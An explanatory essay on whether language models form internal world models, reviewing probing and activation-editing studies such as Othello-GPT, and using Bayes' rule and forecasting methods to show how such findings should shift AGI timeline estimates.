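# Which findings about language model world models should move AGI timelines

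## What "world model" and "AGI timeline" mean

A world model is an AI system's internal representation of the state of some domain and how that state changes, which the system can use to answer questions or choose actions. Researchers disagree about whether large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have world models. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has argued that a network acquires one by learning to predict text, while the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that language models lack them altogether. People use both views to predict when artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do) will arrive. If language models already represent the world, AGI may only require further development of the same kind of system; otherwise, it may have to wait for a different kind.

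This disagreement is partly about facts and partly about what words mean. A rough picture of what goes on inside a language model makes it easier to separate the two.

### How a language model works

A language model takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token. Tokens are short words, fragments of longer ones, or punctuation marks. Nearly all current models use a network design called the transformer, which first turns each token into a long list of numbers that also encodes the token's position. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, often dozens. In each layer, components called attention heads carry information between positions, for example from "France" to "is" in "The capital of France is", and a small neural network then transforms the numbers at each position separately. Each layer adds its results to the lists instead of overwriting them, so later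 layers can still use what earlier ones computed. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) compares the list to a memory that attention heads read from and write to. After the last layer, the network converts the final list into probabilities, software picks a token and appends it to the text, and the process repeats.

The network's weights, usually billions of them, stay the same whatever text comes in. Its activations are the intermediate numbers it computes for a particular text. Researchers mostly look for world models in the activations.

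Developers set the weights by training the network to predict the next token. They give it a stretch of real text, compare its probabilities with the token that came next, and adjust every weight slightly to make that token more likely. They repeat this over a large part of the internet. Nobody labels the cities as cities or supplies a chessboard, so if the activations contain a map or a board, training produced it because it helped with prediction.

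Developers then fine-tune the model by continuing its training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions with good answers. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader (a person, another model, or a program that checks the result) scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Models now also write out intermediate reasoning steps before the answer, and those steps become part of their input. With tool use, the model outputs a command, ordinary software carries it out, and the model receives the result as text.

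When a network predicts the next token in a single pass, without writing anything in between, any model it has of a chess position must be in its activations. A system that writes out the position after each move, or calls a chess program, can keep the position in the text or the program instead. Most experiments on world models have examined networks without these aids, while AGI forecasts are about whole systems, which may include them.

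### Senses of "world model"

The idea of a world model is older than AI. In 1943 the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that an organism carries a "small-scale model" of external reality in its head. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* quotes him as saying that the organism can use this model to "try out various alternatives, conclude which is the best of them" and react accordingly. For example, a person can predict that stepping in front of a train would be dangerous without doing it.

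In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) built a three-part agent that used a world model to play a car-racing game. One part compressed each video frame into 32 numbers, a second predicted the next compressed frame from the current one, the agent's action and a running memory, and a tiny controller with 867 parameters drove the car. With only the compressed frames as input, the car wobbled and scored 632 on average. The average rose to 906 when the controller also received the predictor's memory, just above the 900 that counts as solving the game. For a second game, they trained the controller entirely on frames simulated by the predictor, then used it in the real game.

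Yann LeCun, Meta's longtime chief AI scientist, uses the term in much the same way. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes a design in which the world model is one of six modules. It fills in what the sensors have missed and predicts what would follow from a proposed series of actions. A human driver does something similar when slowing at a junction in case the other car fails to stop. Engineers build the model into such systems, so nobody has to search for it. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) contrast this with networks that have no such module but seem to form internal maps.

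Marcus, in *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, uses "world model" to mean a "persistent, stable, updatable" representation of the entities in some slice of the world. His examples include a database of people and their addresses, the board inside a chess program, and the running estimate of position that lets a wandering ant head straight home. This definition is weaker than LeCun's in that the model need not predict anything, as a database by itself does not, but stronger in that the model must be explicit. An engineer can point to the part of a chess program that holds the board, but cannot find the place in a language model that holds everything about one person.

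In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell asks for a model that captures causes, compresses what it covers, can run as a simulation and is easy to get answers from. A huge collection of special-case rules might give the right answers and still fail her test, since it is neither compressed nor easy to use. Mitchell also describes a ranking of models from Jacob Andreas of MIT, with the solar system as the example. The lowest is a look-up table of memorized answers. A map comes next. It shows which planet is closest to the Sun but not where Mercury will be tomorrow. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, shows tomorrow's positions, but it takes a simulator to work out how Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were five percent heavier. Marcus's database is roughly a continually updated map, while LeCun wants a simulator.

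*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) formally defines a world model as a set of states, Φ, and a mapping φ that assigns each input x to a state φ(x). In chess, x could be a list of moves and φ(x) the resulting position, and many different lists lead to the same position. A task is consistent with the world model if its answer y depends only on the state, so that y = g(φ(x)) for some function g. Determining whether the white king is in check meets this condition, but determining which pawn moved first does not, because two games can reach the same position after different first moves. On this account, a network has learned the world model if, after a few examples of a new task, it generalizes as though only the state mattered.

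Unlike that definition, Li and colleagues' definition refers to the inside of the network. They require a simple function, typically a linear one, that maps the network's activations to a simplified state of the world. For example, the activations of a robot vacuum cleaner's network might encode the robot's place on a floor plan. A program that predicts tic-tac-toe boards perfectly from a look-up table would not qualify. Li and colleagues also set aside the effects of actions, which were the point of having a model for Ha and Schmidhuber.

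Companies such as World Labs use "world model" in another sense, for the video, 3D and robotics simulators they sell (Scientific American, *The next AI revolution could start with world models*).

A single network can therefore have a world model by Li and colleagues' standard and lack one by Marcus's, even if both agree on every measurement. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) still calls the term "surprisingly ambiguous" and adopts a definition that covers any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decisions. Any competent language model would probably meet this definition.

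### Decodable, used, coherent, transferable

Saying what a study has shown about one network in one domain is usually more productive than using the phrase "world model". Most of the evidence concerns four claims, each requiring more of the network than the last.

The weakest sense of "world model" is that the state can be decoded from the network's activations. Researchers record the activations while the network processes, for example, a list of chess moves, then train a probe, which is a small classifier or regression, to predict what stands on each square. If the probe is right about games that were not in its training data, the activations contain that information. Millière and Buckner use a pond to illustrate why this is a modest result. If someone threw in block letters that spell a word, a sensitive enough instrument could recover the word from the ripples, but the pond makes no use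 of it. Li and colleagues add that the state may already have been easy to read off the input. They call a world model "learned" only if an equally simple probe fails on the raw input.

A stronger claim is that the network causally uses the representation. Researchers test this with an intervention, in which they edit the activations and check whether the output changes as predicted. Millière and Buckner describe a version in which researchers run a model on "The capital of France is" and save its activations. They then run it on the same sentence about Germany, but swap in one component's saved activations from the France run. If the answer changes from Berlin to Paris, that component carries information the model uses. Li and colleagues recount an older case, in which a network that learned to predict the next character of Amazon reviews had a neuron that tracked whether a review was favourable.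 Holding the neuron at one value made the network generate positive text, and holding it at another made the text negative.

The next property is coherence, which means that the parts of the model agree with one another, so it treats different routes to the same state the same way. For example, whether a bank customer deposits £100 at once or £50 twice, her balance and the amount she can withdraw are the same. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) turns this into a test for any domain with a finite set of states and fixed rules for moving between them. If two sequences lead to the same state, the network should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different states, it should allow at least one continuation after one sequence but not after the other.

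The most demanding of the four is transfer, where structure learned in one task helps with a different task that depends on the same structure. For example, a postal worker who has learned a town's layout by delivering letters can use that knowledge to suggest a good place for a new bus stop.

A network can pass one of these tests and fail the next. Li and colleagues point out that a state can be decodable but unused if one part of the activations contains it and the later layers read only another part. A probe would then succeed, but editing the state would have no effect. The usual candidate for use without coherence is Othello-GPT, a small transformer that learned a board game from lists of moves. Editing its internal board changes its moves as predicted, but Mitchell, in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, reports evidence that the board consists of many local rules, some of which contradict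 each other.

The gap between decodable and coherent world models is the best measured. Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi trips in Manhattan. In the one trained on shortest routes, a probe identified the current intersection 91% of the time, and almost every turn the network produced was legal. But when the researchers gave it two different routes to the same intersection, with the same destination, it allowed the same continuations only about one time in ten. They did not edit the activations, so the experiment doesn't show whether the network used the location the probe could read. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) cites this work for the general warning that probes can make an unsound internal model look sound.

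The closest example of the last gap, coherence without transfer, is the orbit experiment by Vafa, Chang and colleagues. Their transformer accurately predicted the paths of planets, even in solar systems that were new to it. But when they fine-tuned it to predict the force on a planet, its outputs implied a law of gravity that bore no resemblance to Newton's. The experiment shows good prediction without transfer, but accurate orbits alone don't establish that the network's internal model of the planets was coherent.

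The order is also not one of strict logical implication. The tic-tac-toe look-up table would pass a coherence test perfectly, since the test depends only on outputs, but it contains no model by Li and colleagues' standard.

### What an AGI date is a date for

An AGI timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches some stated level of general ability. People tend to quote a single year from it, which leaves out most of the information in the distribution. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published a scenario titled *AI 2027*, and many readers took the title as a prediction of the year. The group later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely single year, but that their medians, the dates by which they gave even odds, were somewhat later. For example, a forecaster might give 2027 a 15% chance, more than any other year, while the cumulative probability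 doesn't reach 50% until 2030.

"AGI by 2030" is then shorthand for the share of the distribution that falls before some point in 2030, and it has no definite meaning until someone defines AGI. Some forecasters omit the definition. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that the *State of AI Report 2026* ends its list of predictions with "AGI 2027" without defining AGI, and asks how anyone will score the prediction a year later.

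The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, avoids the problem by forecasting separate milestones:

- Automated coder. An AI company that had to choose would sooner lose all its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. This is the wording, in paraphrase, of Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*.
- Superhuman AI researcher. A company would pick a research staff of AI systems alone over the best human researchers in the world working without AI, according to Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*.
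- Top-expert-dominating AI. Lifland and colleagues define this as AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.
- Superintelligence. In AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) this means AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The automated-coder test is easy to misread. It compares losing the AI with losing the human engineers, so a company could prefer to keep its AI even while its engineers still did valuable work that the AI did worse. The same group has also described the milestone as "full automation of coding", which sounds like a higher bar. A forecaster who uses the first definition could therefore give an earlier date than one who uses the second.

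Different definitions explain only some of the gaps between forecasts. Lee reports that LEAP, an expert panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, counts AI as AGI when it outperforms the top tenth of experts on 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost. Apart from the cost limit, that looks easier to achieve than top-expert-dominating AI. Yet the panel's median forecast in spring 2026 was 2050, while Lifland and colleagues in November gave top-expert-dominating AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. The two groups must disagree about the pace of progress or have looked at different evidence.

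The choice of milestone also affects how much a missing world model would matter. Marcus quotes a test from Peter Voss, who helped coin the term AGI, in which an AI with a graduate's general education must learn a few ordinary remote jobs as well as a person would, with no more time or help. A system that could not build a coherent picture of an unfamiliar workplace might fail that test for years. It might become an automated coder in the meantime, because a coding agent can run its program, read the error message and try again.

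## When a research finding should change a forecast

A finding about world models changes an AGI forecast only if the forecast depends on what the finding is about. A finding can therefore matter a great deal to the science of language models and have almost no bearing on when AGI will arrive. A crux is a question whose answer would substantially change someone's forecast, or any other belief. Sabien's *Double Crux* gives the example of a person who wants schools to have dress codes because they believe the codes reduce distraction and soften class differences. If good evidence showed that dress codes do neither, the person might well drop the idea.

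The crux of arguments about language models is usually the sufficiency hypothesis (S), the claim that scaling and refining present methods (large pretrained models, reinforcement learning, written reasoning and tools) will reach AGI without another major invention. If S is false, AGI will require such an invention and will probably take longer.

In a June 2024 LessWrong post on nearly the same question, *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, eggsyntax argued that if language models cannot reason in a general way, and neither scale nor added tools make up for it, AGI is at least one significant breakthrough away. Eggsyntax gave a 65% chance that the current architecture, with tools, would improve enough to do original AI research. In the later *General Reasoning in LLMs*, eggsyntax saw no fundamental limit and gave 85% for meaningful contributions to AI research and 80% for AGI, provided nothing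 interrupts progress, such as a shortage of data or computing power.

### Bayes' rule and a worked example

A forecaster who thinks S is a crux can split the forecast in two. For any date T,

P(AGI by T) = P(AGI by T | S) × P(S) + P(AGI by T | not S) × P(not S)

where the vertical bar means "given that". Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, splits the probability of an AI catastrophe in the same way. He imagines someone who is 80% sure that GPT-6, then years away, will be "scary smart", and who puts catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. The overall probability is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 42%.

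Research findings enter through P(S). Bayes' rule gives the size of the change, and it is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the finding = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how probable the finding is if the hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. Yudkowsky (2016) uses the example of a medical test in *Introduction to Bayes' rule*. One patient is sick for every four who are healthy, and the test comes back positive for 90% of the sick and 30% of the healthy. The ratio is 3, so a positive result raises the odds of sickness from 1:4 to 3:4, or a probability of 43%.

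The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose a forecaster gives S a probability of 0.6, and gives AGI by 2030 a probability of 0.7 if S is true and 0.15 if S is false. The forecast is 0.42 + 0.06, or 48%. The forecaster then learns of a finding that is three times as likely if S is false as if S is true. The odds on S fall from 3:2 to 1:2, P(S) falls to a third, and the forecast drops to about 33%. If the finding is only 1.2 times as likely when S is false, the forecast barely changes, dropping to about 46%.

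The last column below shows the case where a missing invention would come quickly, so the probability of AGI by 2030 is 0.5 even if S is false.

| Finding | P(S) afterwards | AGI by 2030, slow invention (0.15) | AGI by 2030, quick invention (0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% | 62% |
| 1.2 times as likely if S is false | 56% | 46% | 61% |
| 3 times as likely if S is false | 33% | 33% | 57% |

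The strong finding lowers P(S) by the same amount in both columns. But the change in the forecast is the change in P(S) multiplied by the gap between the two conditional forecasts, which is 55 points in one column and 20 in the other. So two people can agree on what an experiment showed and what it implies for S, and still disagree about whether it matters for the date.

The example also assumes that the finding affects the forecast only by changing the probability of S. Some findings might instead suggest that present methods will reach AGI, but more slowly, which would lower P(AGI by 2030 | S) directly.

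### Four tests for a finding

The arithmetic suggests four questions to ask about any finding before changing a forecast:

1. Would it look different if S were false?
2. Does it hold for current full systems, and not only for small or old ones?
3. Has it survived new generations of models?
4. Does it add anything once people have measured the systems' abilities directly?

If a finding is equally likely whether or not S is true, the ratio is one and the odds don't change, however striking the finding is. The clearest cases are broken tests. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* cited poor results on a planning benchmark, but a commenter pointed out that one of its scheduling problems depended on a travel time the text never gave, so any system would fail it. Less obviously, a failure may have an explanation that is consistent with S being either true or false. The post reports an argument from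 the AI researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken that failures on long tasks may come from unreliability. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete 15 steps in a row only 46% of the time, compared with 86% for a model that gets each step right 99% of the time. Someone who believes S would therefore also expect the less reliable model to fail most of these tasks.

The question about full systems matters because S is about large models with reinforcement learning, written reasoning and tools. A result from a small network bears on S only if full systems are similar, so it is weaker evidence. Suppose full systems have a 60% chance of having some limit if S is false and a 20% chance if S is true, a ratio of 3. Suppose also that a small network would show the limit 90% of the time if full systems have it, and 70% of the time if they don't, because small networks have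 many limits of their own. The chance of finding the limit in the small network is then 82% if S is false and 74% if S is true. The ratio is now about 1.1, and the forecast in the example would fall from 48% to 47%. The same reasoning applies to the network trained on Manhattan taxi directions, and equally to encouraging results, such as finding a clear internal representation of a game board in a small transformer.

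New generations of models matter because S is a claim about where present methods lead as developers improve them. A failure should persist if it reflects something the whole approach cannot do, and shrink if it comes from too little scale or the wrong training. Eggsyntax's 2024 post relied partly on puzzles about rearranging coloured blocks, which even the largest models almost always failed once researchers had disguised the wording. A few months later, eggsyntax added a note at the top to report that OpenAI's o1-preview did much better on both the plain and the disguised puzzles, and to argue that this should move people significantly towards thinking that language models can reason generally. If a lasting failure would have been evidence against S, its disappearance must be evidence for S, so a sceptic should find S more likely as well as dropping the objection.

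The question about direct measurement rests on the idea of screening off, which Weatherson traces to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. LessWrong's *Screening Off* says that B screens off C from A if P(A | B and C) = P(A | B), so someone who knows B learns nothing more about A from C. *Argument Screens Off Authority* gives the example of a sprinkler that makes the pavement slippery. If the sprinkler tends to run at night, nightfall is a reason to expect a slippery pavement, but not for someone who already knows whether the sprinkler is on.

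An incoherent internal map would delay AGI mainly by making systems bad at certain kinds of work. Someone who has measured how well current systems do that work therefore learns less from discovering that the map is incoherent. The discovery can still matter, because measurements cover only today's systems and the tasks people thought to test, while a forecast also depends on later systems and untested tasks. A finding about a model's internals is most useful when it predicts where a trend in measured abilities will stop.

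### Related results and expected failures

People often support a view about timelines with a list of papers, and Bayes' rule seems to allow this. Arbital's *Bayes' rule* explains that pieces of evidence add up once you take logarithms. In the example, five findings that are each 1.2 times as likely if S is false would have a combined ratio of about 2.5 and lower the forecast from 48% to 36%.

That calculation is right only if the findings are independent given whether S is true, and results from one experimental setup rarely are. If researchers train one small transformer on one kind of data and measure its coherence in five ways, a quirk of the data or too little training could spoil all five measurements. After seeing one bad score, a forecaster should expect the others to be bad whether or not S is true. In the extreme case, the other four add no information and the forecast stays at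 46%. Repeating the experiment with a different architecture, or in a current commercial system, would be more informative than a sixth measurement of the same transformer.

Failures that everyone saw coming are also weak evidence. Yudkowsky, in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, derives this from the ordinary rules of probability. For any possible result E,

P(S) = P(S | E) × P(E) + P(S | not E) × P(not E)

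so the average of the probabilities a person might end up with, weighted by how likely each is, must equal the one they have now. A very likely small move one way has to balance an unlikely large move the other way.

Suppose models would fail a new test with probability 90% if S is false and 75% if S is true. With P(S) at 0.6, the forecaster expects a failure with probability 81%. A failure would lower the forecast for 2030 from 48% to 46%, and a pass would raise it to 58%. A failure this predictable can't be strong evidence, whatever the two probabilities are. For this forecaster, a result with an 81% chance of happening can be at most about 1.5 times as likely if S is false as if S is true. So if a sceptic builds a test that current models are almost sure to fail, a pass would change the forecast more than a failure would.

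The same rule applies to people who believe S when a new model beats the last one on a familiar benchmark, since they expected it to. Carlsmith adds that it isn't irrational to know which way your forecast will probably move. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election should expect the newspaper to make them surer. The rule limits the size of the change they should expect. For example, someone who gives AGI by 2030 a 20% chance should think there is at most a 50% chance that their estimate will ever reach 40%.

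### Conditional trees

The Forecasting Research Institute has developed a method for finding informative questions before the answers are known. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) applied it to the question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, but the method would also work for AGI dates. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, generalists with strong forecasting records. Each interviewee gave a probability of extinction, then named an event that would change that probability a lot and had at least a 10% chance of happening by some nearer date, such as 2030. The interviewees then supposed that this event had happened and looked for another, later one. In the resulting tree, each branch leads to a revised probability.

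The team turned the interviews into 75 precise questions and scored them by "value of information". For a question c and an ultimate question U,

VOI = P(c) × KL(P(U | c) ‖ P(U)) + P(not c) × KL(P(U | not c) ‖ P(U))

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the revised probability is from the original one. An event that would change everything but almost certainly won't happen gets a low score. Dividing by the highest possible score gives the share of the uncertainty about U that the answer would remove on average.

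By this measure, the test that models had an 81% chance of failing would remove about 0.7% of the uncertainty about whether AGI arrives by 2030. Even learning for certain whether S is true would remove only 23%, or 3% if a missing invention would come quickly.

Real scores are also mostly low. Eight superforecasters rated a selection of the interview questions, and seven of them also rated popular questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. The best interview question, about AI causing over a million deaths and the world responding ineffectively, scored 6.3%, compared with 0.28% for the best question from the sites. Among questions due to be resolved by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as those from the sites.

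How informative a question was also depended heavily on who was answering. The question of whether machines would match human intelligence before 2040 scored 4.2% among experts worried about AI and 0.14% among the superforecasters, who were sceptical of the risk. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, from another of the institute's projects, describes sceptics who were unmoved by theoretical arguments but would change their views after real demonstrations of dangerous abilities. If people split the same way over timelines, a finding about a network's internals could change some forecasters' estimates but not others'.

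McCaslin and colleagues also ran into the problem of related evidence. They asked the superforecasters about all sixteen combinations of answers to four high-scoring questions. If all four came out badly, the group's estimated probability of extinction would be about 11 times as high. Multiplying the average increases for each question alone would give a factor of over 1,400, and a probability well above 100%. A few extreme answers inflated those averages and account for part of the gap, but the gap is still a good reason to ask about combinations directly.

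The scores come from very few people, many of whom struggled at first to give consistent conditional forecasts. A more basic limitation is that value of information measures how much people expect to change their minds, not whether they would be right to do so.

### Is S too vague to have a probability?

All of these calculations require a probability for S, but S may be too vague to have one. The line between a refinement and a major invention isn't obvious. For example, training models with reinforcement learning to write out long chains of reasoning could count as either. A forecaster who classes every success as a refinement after the fact can never be wrong about S. Eggsyntax conceded in a footnote that the 65% estimate "isn't really operationalizable at all", and was unwilling to bet on either side at those odds.

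Even with a clear definition, a single number might leave out too much. Lohn (2026) argues this about AI catastrophes in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*. He imagines a six-sided die with only three sides visible, one with a star and two blank. The visible sides guarantee only one star on the die and allow as many as four, but someone going by them alone might put the probability of rolling a star at 1/3. Lohn suggests reporting three numbers that add up to one: certainty that something will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. In that notation, a probability of 0.6 for S might stand for [0.6, 0.4, 0], a settled view, or for [0.06, 0.04, 0.9], which is mostly ignorance.

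Replacing S with something people can check would help. Sabien advises defining terms and finding specific test cases before arguing. For example, a forecaster could ask whether the first AI to meet the automated-coder definition will be a transformer trained on text prediction and reinforcement learning, using ordinary software tools. This question leaves out some of what people mean by S, but it could be settled once such an AI exists. Forecasts that use words instead of numbers can also be vague. Sabien retells a story about the CIA analyst Sherman Kent, whose colleagues had all agreed to write "serious possibility" in a report, but had in mind probabilities ranging from 20% to 80%.

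A forecaster can also try a range of values for P(S) and see whether the conclusion holds. If P(S) is anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9 and the other numbers in the example stay the same, the finding that is three times as likely if S is false lowers the forecast by 8 to 15 points. The one that is 1.2 times as likely lowers it by 1 to 2.5 points. So even a rough estimate of P(S) is enough to tell whether a finding matters.

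This helps less with the likelihood ratio, because "not S" could mean that one modest idea is missing or that the whole approach is a dead end. A failure on unfamiliar problems might be quite likely if the approach is a dead end, but no more likely than under S if only a modest idea is missing. A single ratio for "not S" would therefore depend on how likely each case is. *Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses* defends explicit updating as long as people keep track of the assumptions behind it. Here that means splitting "not S" into these two cases, giving each its own probability and forecast for 2030, and judging how likely the finding would be under each.

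## Board-game models: reading and editing the board inside the network

The best-known evidence that learning to predict the next token can produce a world model comes from Othello. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer on lists of moves, then looked for the board state in its activations. Board games suit this work because researchers can calculate the true state after every move and compare it with what they find in the network.

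In Othello, Black and White take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board that starts with four discs in the middle. Every move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the same colour, and trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so you usually have to follow the game from the start to work out who holds a square.

### Learning Othello from lists of moves

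The network, Othello-GPT, has eight layers and a list of 512 activations for each move. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc, so a game is a sequence such as E3, D3, C4. The training data contained no rules, no picture of a board and no indication of whose turn it was. Before training, the tokens for two neighbouring squares had no more in common than those for opposite corners.

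Li and colleagues trained one copy of the network on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on a much smaller set of championship games. The first copy's top-ranked move was illegal 0.01% of the time and the second's 5.17%, compared with 93.29% for a network with random weights. To check for memorization, they trained another copy without any game that opened with C5, one of Black's four possible first moves. Its error rate on games it had never seen was only 0.02%.

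So the network had done more than memorize its training games. But it could have been using many statistical regularities, such as which squares players tend to fill late, without tracking the board.

### Reading the board with probes

The team trained 64 probes, one for each square, to tell from the network's activations whether the square was black, white or empty. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score for each of the three answers. Even in the best layer, linear probes misclassified 20.4% of squares, not much better than the roughly 27% on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes, which add a small layer of artificial neurons between the activations and the scores, misclassified only 1.7%, compared with 26.2% on the untrained network.

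A nonlinear probe may compute the board itself rather than read it from the network's activations. The rules determine the board after any list of moves, so if the activations only preserved the list, a powerful enough probe could recover it and calculate the board. For this reason, Mitchell says in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* that she was unimpressed by the original result.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can do by itself. They trained probes on ELMo, an older language network, to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed random label, so "dog" might count as a preposition wherever it appeared. ELMo's knowledge of grammar doesn't help with these labels, so a probe can only memorize them. The probe's selectivity is its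 accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random labels. The difference, called selectivity, was 26 points. A nonlinear probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The nonlinear probe could learn almost any labelling, so its score on real parts of speech is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced its accuracy. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as a check on probe results.

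Li and colleagues compared trained and untrained networks. The comparison shows that traces of the moves in a network's activations were not always enough for the nonlinear probe to calculate the board. But it doesn't rule out that training only made the list of moves easier to read, and that the probe itself worked out which discs had changed colour.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, largely settled the matter by changing the probes' labels. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both sides. To tell whether a move is legal, it needs to distinguish the discs of the player about to move from the opponent's, whatever their colours. So they trained linear probes to classify squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty", where "mine" means black on Black's turns and white on White's.

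| Method | Labels | Accuracy in best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Guess the most common state of that square at that move | black, white, empty | 61.8% |
| Linear probe | black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear probe | black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear probe | mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

Linear probes did poorly on the old labels because they use the same weights on every turn. If some combination of activations is high when the disc on D4 belongs to the player about to move, a high value means the disc is black on Black's turns and white on White's. Weights that help the probe on Black's turns therefore hurt it on White's. A nonlinear probe can combine the value with whose turn it is, which is probably why it did so well.

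A recent check suggests that the new labels matter even more than these accuracies imply. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, calculated the accuracy of a simple method that records who placed each disc and ignores every later change of colour. This method gets 80% of squares right, while the linear probe for black and white got 74%, so the probe's score is no evidence that the network works out which discs change colour. With the relative labels, the simple method gets 81% and the linear probe 99%, which closes over nine-tenths of the gap between the simple method and perfect accuracy. Mitchell changed her mind too, after she and her collaborators tried and failed to disprove Nanda and colleagues' claims.

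### Editing the board

Even a perfect linear probe shows only that the board can be decoded from the network's activations. Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2021) treats this as one of the method's main weaknesses. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, then testing them by other means, such as interventions.

An Othello network can contain a board that it doesn't use. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained versions of Othello-GPT with as few as one layer. Even the smallest played legal moves about 95% of the time, and linear probes could read most of the board from one-layer networks. When the researchers edited that board, four-layer networks changed their choice of moves accordingly, but one-layer networks didn't.

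The following position, worked out from the rules, shows what an edit involves. Black opens at E3 and White replies at D3. Black now has discs on E3, E4 and E5, and White has discs on D3, D4 and D5. Black's legal moves are C2, C3, C4, C5 and C6.

Suppose the disc on D4 were black instead. C4 would become illegal, because the only disc it could trap was the white one on D4. D2 and D6 would become legal, because they would trap the white discs on D3 and D5 against the black disc on D4. The other four moves would stay legal. To test whether the network uses its internal board, researchers try to produce this change without altering the list of moves:

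1. They run the network on "E3, D3" and stop partway through the layers. The probe reads D4 as "yours", since the disc is White's and Black is about to move.
2. They change the activations for the latest move until the probe reads D4 as "mine". Li and colleagues did this in many small steps, each time nudging the activations in the direction that brought the probe's answer closer to the altered board. Nanda and colleagues simply added a vector: x′ = x + αp, where x is the list of activations, p is the probe's direction for "mine" on D4, and α sets the size of the change.
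3. They make the same edit in later layers, because those layers can otherwise bring back information about the original board.
4. They let the network finish and look at its top six moves, since the altered board has six legal moves. Every illegal move among the six counts as an error, and so does every legal move missing from them.

If the network uses the edited board, C4 should drop out of its top moves and D2 and D6 should appear. Otherwise, its predictions should still fit the original board.

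Li and colleagues ran this test on 1,000 positions. Scored against the altered boards, the network's predictions averaged 0.12 errors after the edit, compared with 2.68 without it. They also tried 1,000 altered boards that, like the example above, no legal game could produce. The average there was 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 without the edit. This second result is stronger because the network can't have learned what to play on those boards from games that reached them.

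Nanda and colleagues' single addition worked just as well, with 0.10 errors when they changed a disc's colour and 0.02 when they erased one. It is also more convincing, because a long search for activations that satisfy a probe could in principle find strange ones that affect the network for other reasons. Adding the probe's own direction is much less likely to do that.

However, Hazineh and colleagues found that edits to Othello-GPT's internal board worked mainly in the middle layers and early in the game. Edits in the last two layers had no effect, although probes could read the board there almost perfectly. Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30, the correct legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board. A simpler method may be enough to find legal moves when few squares are empty. Editing the board still changed the predictions in these endgames, so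 the network probably uses more than one method at once.

### Other networks and other games

Othello-GPT is one small network, and larger language models might not learn the game in the same way. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5 with about seven billion parameters. When trained on the full set of more than 20 million random games, all seven made illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. When trained on 20,000 games, they did so 24–38% of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, error rates were 3–6% even with all the data.

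Yuan and Søgaard also compared models already trained on ordinary text with copies that started from random weights. The earlier training usually made no difference to performance or made it worse. If training on text had given these models a general ability to track states, one might have expected them to learn Othello from fewer games.

The paper's main argument for a shared world model is less persuasive. Yuan and Søgaard matched up the activations of pairs of models and found similarities of roughly 70–97%. But two models could have similar activations because both encode the list of moves, even if neither encodes the board. The models they compared had also trained on only 20,000 games. On random games, those models still made an illegal move about a quarter of the time or more, so the high similarity can't depend on having learned the rules well.

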